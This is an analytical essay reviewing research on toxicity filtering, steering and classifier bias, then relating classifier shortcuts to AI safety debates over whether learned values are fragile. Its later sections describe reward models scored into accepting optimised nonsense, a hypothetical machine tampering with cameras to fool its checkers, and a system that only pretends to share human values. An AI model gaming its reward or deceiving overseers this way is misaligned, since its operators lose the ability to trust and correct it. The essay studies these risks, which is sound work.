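These results don't show that filtering web text is a mistake. The models were small, C4 had already been filtered with the word list, and 4chan posts differ from the medical pages and novels that a filter may remove. Li and colleagues' measures would detect a general loss of fluency but wouldn't show whether a steered model had stopped writing about the groups in its prompts.

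Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that later training bypasses a model's ability to write toxic text without erasing it, and that further fine-tuning can easily bring that ability back. They conclude that developers might as well teach the model about toxicity properly. But if a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone could switch off the steering and get the model that scored 49.5, so the same finding is also a reason to filter.

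### Blocking and steering output

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, compared filtering the training text with filtering the output. Their training filters removed documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of C4. These thresholds aren't comparable with those of Longpre and colleagues, whose 0.3 threshold removed more text than 0.2 did here. The output filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate BERT classifier scored below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score.

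The unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 87% of toxic prompts. The strictest training filter lowered this to 41%, the output filter to 31%, and the two together to 8%. These figures are based on Perspective's toxicity scores, so Welbl and colleagues also had people rate 300 continuations for each setting. The human ratings fell roughly in line with Perspective's, which is good evidence that detoxification removed real abuse.

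Perspective's scores often disagreed with human ratings for continuations it scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, most of these were false positives, because real abuse had become rare while the classifier's usual errors remained. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering this model's scores further would partly mean training it not to write "gay".

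The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting text, to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. The loss rose more for text about actresses than about male actors, more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English.

The classifier can also show a difference between dialects that human raters don't see. With the strictest training filter, Perspective classified at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% in white-aligned English. Human toxicity ratings of 100 continuations per dialect averaged 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, with standard errors about as large as the difference.

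Loss can miss the disappearance of a whole topic. Suppose an output filter accepts any given text $x$ with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Filtering multiplies the text's probability by its acceptance probability and then scales up all the accepted texts, so for a text of $n$ tokens

$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln p_{\text{filtered}}(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\ln p(x) - \frac{1}{n}\ln \epsilon$$

A filter could block 99 out of 100 harmless texts about a minority and hardly change the loss on such texts. At that rate, the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046 per token. By comparison, the strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 even on the documents least likely to be toxic. Welbl and colleagues therefore treat a large gap between groups as evidence of bias, but not a small gap as evidence of fairness.

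Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested how stronger detoxification affects GPT-2's perplexity on harmless tweets. They used four methods, all based on toxicity labels from Civil Comments. One method, PPLM, uses a classifier's gradient to adjust the network's internal state during generation. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with minority identity terms.

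Another method, GeDi, combines GPT-2's predictions with those of a smaller model trained to favour non-toxic text. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. With GeDi at its strongest setting, perplexity was almost 400 times as high.

Strong steering can turn a moderate bias in the classifier into a near ban on some harmless text. Suppose a simplified steering rule multiplies the probability of each continuation by $q^{\omega}$, where $q$ is the classifier's probability that the text is harmless and $\omega$ sets the strength. Two continuations are equally harmless, but the classifier gives 0.9 to one and 0.6 to the other, which names a minority. The rule favours the first by a factor of 1.5 at $\omega = 1$, 7.6 at $\omega = 5$ and 58 at $\omega = 10$.

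Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's, using 50 prompts in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the text was worse after prompts in African-American English, and the models were more likely to change the subject. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's Zo chatbot, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam, as a deployed example of avoidance.

They blame the link between minority language and toxic labels in the training data. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that the methods were trained on news-site comments, and African-American tweets may differ from those comments more than white-aligned tweets do. Rerunning the methods with corrected labels would help distinguish between the two explanations.

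### Grading with a tool that changes

Toxicity scores from different dates are comparable only if the classifier stays the same. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published Perspective scores date from 2020. In February 2023, Perspective rated 11,676 of the prompts toxic, down from 21,744. They report this as a 49% reduction, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

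They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models. The share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while the least toxic models hardly moved. Many models had such similar shares that a small change in the tool outweighed the differences between them.

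This drift can make a new detoxification method look better than it is. If researchers score their own model today and copy another model's result from an old paper, part of the apparent improvement comes from the newer version of Perspective. For one method, the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although its outputs hadn't changed. Pozzobon and colleagues advise rescoring every text and recording the date.

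The new scores may well be more accurate, since Jigsaw retrained Perspective partly to correct its biases. The rescoring shows that Perspective's standard changed, but determining whether it improved would require human ratings of the prompts whose scores changed.

### The same tool at every stage

Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop in which Perspective labels the training examples, filters the text and then scores the resulting model. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, used Perspective to choose its texts and label its prompts, and researchers then use Perspective to score what models write in response.

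Using the same classifier to filter training data and to measure toxicity can reward a model for repeating the classifier's mistakes. In a hypothetical example, 5% of a model's outputs are harmless mentions of a minority, and the classifier flags 40% of them, which adds two percentage points to the model's measured toxicity. Developers then filter the training data with that classifier, and the retrained model produces half as many of these mentions. Its measured toxicity drops by one percentage point, but it is no less abusive.

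In the audit of commercial services, Perspective missed about three quarters of ToxiGen's hateful texts. A filter with that error rate leaves most such text in the training data. If the same classifier then grades the model's output, it will usually pass similar text, so this abuse also goes unnoticed.

Hartmann and colleagues argue for this loop from published cases and don't measure its effect. Welbl and colleagues' results support part of the argument, because their human raters disagreed with Perspective most where detoxification had been strongest. They graded the results with Perspective but filtered outputs with a different classifier, which is better than using Perspective for both. But the filter's classifier was trained on Civil Comments, so it may still share some of Perspective's errors, and human ratings are a better check.

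### When filtering is worth its errors

Whether a training filter is worthwhile depends on how much harm it prevents and how much useful text it costs. Let $h$ be the share of documents that are harmful, $r$ the share of those that the filter removes, and $f$ its false positive rate. If removing a harmful document brings a benefit $B$ and losing a harmless one has a cost $C$, the filter pays when

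$$\frac{B}{C} > \frac{(1-h)\,f}{h\,r}$$

Suppose that 1% of documents are harmful and the filter removes 80% of them. With a false positive rate of 2%, it removes about 2.5 harmless documents for each harmful one. That is probably acceptable for ordinary web pages, since many other pages contain similar text. With a false positive rate of 40%, it removes about 50 harmless documents for each harmful one. If those are pages in a minority dialect, $C$ is also higher, because few similar pages remain. A filter can therefore have an acceptable average error rate and still remove much of one group's harmless text.

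The best argument for filtering training data is that it works, as human raters confirmed, and that nobody can switch it off afterwards. Developers who publish model weights therefore have more reason to filter than those who can check every output. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.7 cut toxic output by about a quarter and lowered performance on the other measures by less than 2%. That seems a reasonable trade if the filter's errors don't fall mainly on a few groups, but the averages can't show whether they do.

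Strict filters and word lists are harder to defend. The 0.3 threshold discarded 39% of the text and clearly weakened toxicity detection, while the word list discarded more text than a classifier did for a similar reduction in toxicity. Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers preserve the model's ability to recognise toxicity during pretraining and limit its toxic output later. This advice suits a company that controls access to its model, as long as the later step doesn't depend on a classifier with the same bias.

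### After Perspective

No single tool is set to replace Perspective when it closes. Hartmann and colleagues assess several stand-ins:

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | An open classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions | It inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, covers seven languages (Perspective covers 18), and scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent |
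| OpenAI's moderation service | A free service with 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model without changing its name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Open models that apply a written policy | Results depend on the policy, and researchers rarely keep track of its versions |

Guard models let developers state their definition of harm openly and keep a fixed copy of the model. But they also have lexical shortcuts, as the tests with reclaimed slurs showed. If developers use one language model to label, filter and grade, they will recreate the loop with a different tool. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise calibrated open classifiers with fixed versions and published prompts.

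They have also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the texts, so researchers must get those from the original sources, and some may have disappeared. Developers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but it won't include scores for anything a model writes after the closure. To compare a 2027 model with an older one, researchers will have to score both models' outputs with the same new tool, which is possible only if someone kept the older outputs or can still run the older model.

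## What narrow classifiers show about whether machines can learn human values

Training a toxicity classifier is an attempt to teach a machine one thing people care about by showing it labelled examples. Some writers on AI safety think this method would fail for human values as a whole, and a classifier that flags "I am a gay man" as toxic looks like evidence for their view.

### The claim that value is fragile

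In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the built-in motive of more intelligent machines. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky defends his earlier objection that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

He begins by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible pictures. If a concept is any way of sorting all of them into "yes" and "no", there are $2^{2^{65536}}$ concepts. Each labelled picture halves the number of concepts that fit the labels, so any realistic number of labels still leaves an enormous number of concepts. The learner's tendencies, called its inductive bias, determine which one it picks.

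Text has the same problem. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ five-word strings. The 38 million labelled records behind Perspective's newer model could cover at most one in 84 trillion of them.

Suppose the training pictures of smiles are labelled "yes" and those of frowns, cats, boats and cars are labelled "no". A concept that includes microscopic smiley faces fits these labels as well as one that excludes them. Yudkowsky argues that the choice between such concepts depends on what people want, and that people often work this out only when a new case comes up. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, for instance, don't show whether it is murder to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage.

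He also tells a story, which he says may not be true, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified 100 unseen photos correctly but failed in the army's own tests. The tank photos were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Toxicity classifiers that pass a held-out test and then flag neutral sentences are a better-documented case of the same error.

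Hibbard replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, machines will recognise human expressions more accurately than people do and won't mistake a tiny picture for a face. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he adds that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. The correction is reasonable, but it leaves open where the right answer would come from for an unlabelled kind of case. Hibbard's argument depends on capable learners extending concepts to new cases roughly as people would, and whether they do is an empirical question.

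Yudkowsky's second objection is that a powerful machine could produce smiles by force, even if it had learned "smile" perfectly. Toxicity has a milder version of this problem, because even a perfect classifier would give its best score to text that says nothing of interest.

*Value is Fragile* (2009), also by Yudkowsky, extends the worry from single concepts to human values as a whole. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. He imagines another mind that wants the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether it discovers anything. He concludes that losing one component of human values can destroy almost everything worth having, though he allows that some components could be lost without this happening.

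A value missing from a machine's goals might still survive as a means to something else. A comment on *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of CO2 though nobody aims to. Yudkowsky answers, using boredom as the example, that an efficient machine would explore only until further exploration stopped helping, and would then repeat the best option it had found.

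### How small an error has to be

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that Yudkowsky's examples leave out a whole component of value. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but she doubts that a system trained on plenty of data would make that kind of mistake.

An invented example shows why the kind of mistake matters. Suppose 100 units of effort can be divided between variety, $v$, and pleasure, $p$, and the true value of the resulting future is $\sqrt{vp}$. A machine has learned this value as $v^{w}p^{1-w}$, where the correct weight $w$ is 0.5. It maximizes its learned value by spending $100w$ units on variety.

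| Weight the machine gives to variety | Units spent on variety and pleasure | True value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 and 50 | 50.0 |
| 0.45 | 45 and 55 | 49.7 |
| 0.05 | 5 and 95 | 21.8 |
| 0 | 0 and 100 | 0 |

A weight that is off by a tenth costs less than 1% of the value, while a weight of zero costs all of it.

Grace adds that "human values" covers a range of positions. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A machine whose values fall inside that range would be no worse, in expectation, than having another human in charge. She also says she can't describe a value system that is close enough to human values to come out of extensive training but would still be disastrous if carried out.

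A short proof supports part of this. Let $U$ be the true value of each outcome and $U'$ the learned version, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s^*$ is the best outcome and $s'$ is the one the machine prefers, then

$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The machine loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it optimises. *On the fragility of values* reaches a similar conclusion about a machine that maximises human values plus some other goal, provided the other goal has little weight. It attributes the fragility to the initial definition of the values, which are fairly robust once fully specified.

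The proof requires the error to be small for *every* outcome, including those unlike any training example. A learned version could be almost right about ordinary outcomes and completely wrong about one in which the machine has tampered with the cameras so that everything looks fine to the people checking. Its average error would be tiny, but a machine searching for the highest score could choose that outcome because of the error.

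Toxicity classifiers are useful evidence here because their errors cluster. The BERT model in *UNMASK*, for example, was far less accurate on its worst subgroup than on average. This pattern is closer to the one that worries Grace's critics than to a small error spread evenly over all texts.

Her best-known analogy is about faces. A website of computer-generated faces almost never shows one without a nose, even though faces could be called fragile, since a face without a nose looks wrong. She recalls only one face made of neon green goo. The machine has learned what faces look like better than most people could describe them.

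But a face generator produces typical faces. Searching for the image that a face recogniser scores highest is a different task, and a recogniser can be reliable on photographs but still fail under that search. A machine that uses learned values to choose among plans would be doing something closer to the search.

A machine need not search without limit, though. Developers can have a model draw from plans that people might plausibly make, favouring good ones, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model close to its original text. Grace expects commercial pressure to favour restraint, because customers who can't state their wishes exactly would suffer from a machine that pursues their stated wishes to the limit. But staying close to familiar plans also rules out some good unfamiliar ones, so a company that wants a machine to do something no one has done before will have a reason to loosen the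 restraint.

### Language models that answer moral questions

By 2023, language models could discuss moral questions sensibly, which many readers of early writing on fragility had not expected. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asks what this means for the views of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Barnett distinguishes understanding human values, which a machine may do without revealing what it knows, from providing a function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is, and from caring about human values, which means acting to promote them. He accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack understanding, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares. But he thinks developers will soon be able to use a successor to GPT-4 as an adequate "human value function", because GPT-4 tells good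 outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person and gives its answers openly.

Barnett cites MIRI's publications to show that its researchers had considered this step hard. In 2016, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values means only that machines must learn them, rather than have programmers write them out.

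MIRI's defenders answer that the main difficulty was always getting a machine to care about human values, which Barnett's argument doesn't address. They also deny that ordinary human judgement is a high enough standard. Many people can already make ordinary moral judgements, and nobody knows whether those judgements would remain reliable when a far more capable system searches for plans that win approval.

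The dispute is partly about what "human values" means. Barnett means roughly the answers people give when asked, while some of his critics mean what people would conclude after much longer and better-informed reflection. Barnett considers the second standard an ideal, not a minimum for avoiding disaster. The texts support him on that point, since Yudkowsky has written that his fears don't depend on machines falling short of perfect or exact human values.

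The objection about searching is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which adding a short phrase such as "Solution", or even a single colon, led language models acting as judges to score answers highly regardless of quality. Those models would presumably have rejected the claim that a colon improves an answer if asked directly. If developers used such a model as a value function, any system optimising against it could learn to get high scores the same way.

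### The argument from toxicity classifiers

Written out, the inference from toxicity classifiers to human values has four premises:

1. Toxicity classifiers do well on held-out texts from the collections they trained on.
2. Many of them have nevertheless learned something other than toxicity, largely which words tend to accompany the label.
3. When a search or a language model pushes hard on the score, it produces texts that exploit the difference.
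4. Learning human values from examples is the same kind of task, only harder.

A machine that learns human values from examples will probably learn a version that goes badly wrong when the machine pursues it hard.

The first premise is well supported. The second holds for many classifiers, but not when the labels are bad. If raters mark harmless tweets in African-American English as offensive and a network trained on their labels does the same, it has learned what the raters taught it. That error still matters for anyone trying to teach a machine human values, but it isn't evidence about the machine's ability to learn.

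Evidence for the third premise is mixed. Repeating words of praise exploits a sentiment classifier, but a language model can also end up producing only one text when the reward is perfectly accurate. Models trained to lower a toxicity score mostly became bland, which is poor but not disastrous. The step from "exploits the difference" to "goes badly wrong" therefore needs a separate argument about how much power the machine has and what it can do to raise its score.

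The fourth premise is the weakest. Jigsaw's 2017 network could learn about the word "gay" only from its labelled comments. Its failure to learn that the word is harmless is little evidence about a model trained on a large part of the internet, including many books and articles by gay people. Some of the texts were also too short for even a careful reader to tell what the writer meant.

A toxicity classifier can label most comments correctly by counting insults, so its training task doesn't require understanding. To predict the next word across all kinds of writing, a language model has to keep track of who is speaking, what they deny and what they quote. The two tasks are therefore unlikely to produce the same grasp of toxicity.

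Noisy labels and a contested definition of toxicity also make classifiers poor evidence that machines can't learn a concept. If raters split seven to three on whether a comment is toxic, the classifier's "error" may match a defensible minority opinion. But these problems give no reason to expect human values to be easier to learn, since people disagree about justice and welfare at least as much as about rudeness.

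### Why the argument keeps some force

Developers build reward models from language models that already write fluent English, and train them to judge whole answers. Even so, the ten that Christian and colleagues tested, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, ranked "Black people" thousands of places lower than human visitors to a website did. The cause of that gap is uncertain, but small size and poor English ability don't explain it.

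Reward models also give some support to Yudkowsky's point that training data don't determine which concept a model learns. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. The pair that scored "love" and "freedom" differently is an example. Grace could reply that people value both. In that case, the difference between the models fell within the range of human opinion, unlike the low scores for group names.

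Optimisation also finds errors that ordinary tests miss. A hypothetical scorer with 99.9999% accuracy is wrong about only one text in every million, but that text is worthless and gets the highest score. A test on 10,000 random texts would have a 1% chance of including a worthless one. Someone who generated a million texts and kept the highest-scoring one would have a 63% chance of keeping a worthless text, and with ten million texts the chance would be over 99.99%.

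Something similar happened with the reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked. Testing them on random nonsense would have suggested that they could detect it. Only optimisation found the nonsense strings that the models scored above GPT-5's answers.

### From 50% to 52%

The size of the update depends on how surprising shortcuts in small classifiers would be if values were *not* fragile. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that a learned version of a value concept, though it fits ordinary data, usually gives bad results when a machine pursues it hard. Let $S$ be the observation that small toxicity and sentiment classifiers rely on lexical shortcuts. For illustration, suppose that $S$ has a probability of 0.99 if $F$ is true and 0.90 if $F$ is false. Someone who starts at 50% should then move to

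$$P(F \mid S) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.52$$

Someone who starts at 10% should move to about 11%.

The 0.90 is a guess, but it should be high because training would reward small models for counting words even if large models learned human values easily. A reader who starts out 50% confident that large models do not learn human values easily, and who replaces the 0.90 with 0.50, should end up 66% confident, so the dispute is largely about this one probability.

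Further papers on small classifiers add less evidence than the same number of independent findings would. Ten independent findings, each as informative as the first, would raise an estimate of 50% to 72%. But the published findings share a cause, skewed word counts, and often use the same data from Wikipedia or Civil Comments. Once a reader has accepted that small classifiers count words, another example hardly changes the estimate.

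The gibberish result is more informative because a model built to recognise good answers might well have passed the test. Suppose, again for illustration, that such a failure has a probability of 0.95 if $F$ is true and 0.70 if it is false. If the result is independent of the first finding, it raises the estimate from 52% to about 60%. The 0.70 is high because the test was unusual, and a reward model could fail it and still be safe to use in ordinary chatbot training with a penalty.

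### Scale, reasoning and adversarial training

If errors like these shrink as models improve, today's classifiers are weak evidence about the systems that would matter most. On ordinary text, the trend is mostly encouraging. In Hu's 2026 benchmark, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models missed far fewer hateful ToxiGen statements than the smaller one, though it wrongly flagged somewhat more harmless ones. But more capable models don't always do better. RoBERTa, for example, did worse than BERT in its worst subgroup.

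In the same benchmark, reasoning before answering made a small Llama model flag far fewer harmless items but miss more harmful ones. The model became much less likely to flag text overall, with a smaller improvement in telling harmful text from harmless.

Adversarial training works best against edits that the developer anticipated. It fully restored a byte-level model's performance on text with look-alike characters, but training on texts cut down to a few words hardly changed the minimum number of words a model needed to give the same answer as it gave for the full text.

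Open-ended searches, however, still find failures in strong, recent models, including the two reward models that gave high scores to optimised nonsense. Zhang and colleagues also describe an earlier attack, Adv-RM, which trained a language model to write readable answers that one reward model scored highly and others did not. Readable failures are more worrying for ordinary training, because a chatbot could produce them while still writing normal English.

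Both reward models that Zhang and colleagues attacked had about 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how a much larger one would fare. Ranking high on a public benchmark didn't protect them, but resistance to attack is a different property from benchmark rank and could still improve with size. The evidence is consistent with better models making fewer mistakes on the texts people normally write, while a determined search can still find texts that fool them.

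### Knowing a concept and acting on it

A classifier's score, a chatbot's opinion and a trained model's behaviour can all differ. A machine could understand exactly what its developers meant and still act on whatever its training had rewarded. MIRI's researchers illustrate this with evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't decide that contraception is wrong, because they feel no obligation to serve the process that shaped them.

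Language models show small versions of this gap. Models given a definition of reclaimed slurs could repeat the definition's wording but didn't reliably apply it. After GPT-2 was trained to write positive reviews, it still had much of what it needed to write negative ones.

A shortcut in a toxicity classifier therefore shows that one training method, applied to one set of labels, produced a score that doesn't match the concept of toxicity, not that machines are unable to learn the concept. Similarly, a language model that explains why "I am a gay man" is harmless has learned that it is, but a developer who trains a scorer from that model still has to check whether the score reflects what the model learned.

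The argument from classifiers bears mainly on Barnett's second achievement, the function that people can consult. It gives no evidence about whether a machine would care about human values, since a classifier has no goals. Grace treats the possibility that a machine would not care as a separate danger. She thinks learned values could be very close to human ones unless training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share them and whose real aims could be almost anything. Better labels and fewer shortcuts would not rule out such a system.

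### An experiment that could change more minds

A more informative experiment would start with language models that can explain the concept well. Researchers would take several sizes from one family, train each as a scorer on the same labels, and optimise texts to score highly on each one, using the same amount of computation. People, rather than another model, would then judge the highest-scoring texts. This would test whether the gap between the scores and the human judgements shrinks as the models grow.

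The researchers should also prompt each original language model to evaluate, in words, the texts that fooled the scorer built from it. If the model calls them nonsense, it had the relevant knowledge, and training failed to transfer that knowledge to the score. If it praises them too, the problem lies in the original model as well as the scorer. Some runs should keep the texts readable to stay close to real use, since a failure that appears only in strings of code fragments matters less for a chatbot.

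Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gap has a 0.8 probability of persisting in the largest models if value concepts are fragile and a 0.3 probability if they aren't. If we started at 50% that value concepts are fragile, finding the gap would raise that to 73%, and finding that it had closed would lower it to 22%. Either result would be far more informative than finding another small classifier that flags the word "gay".
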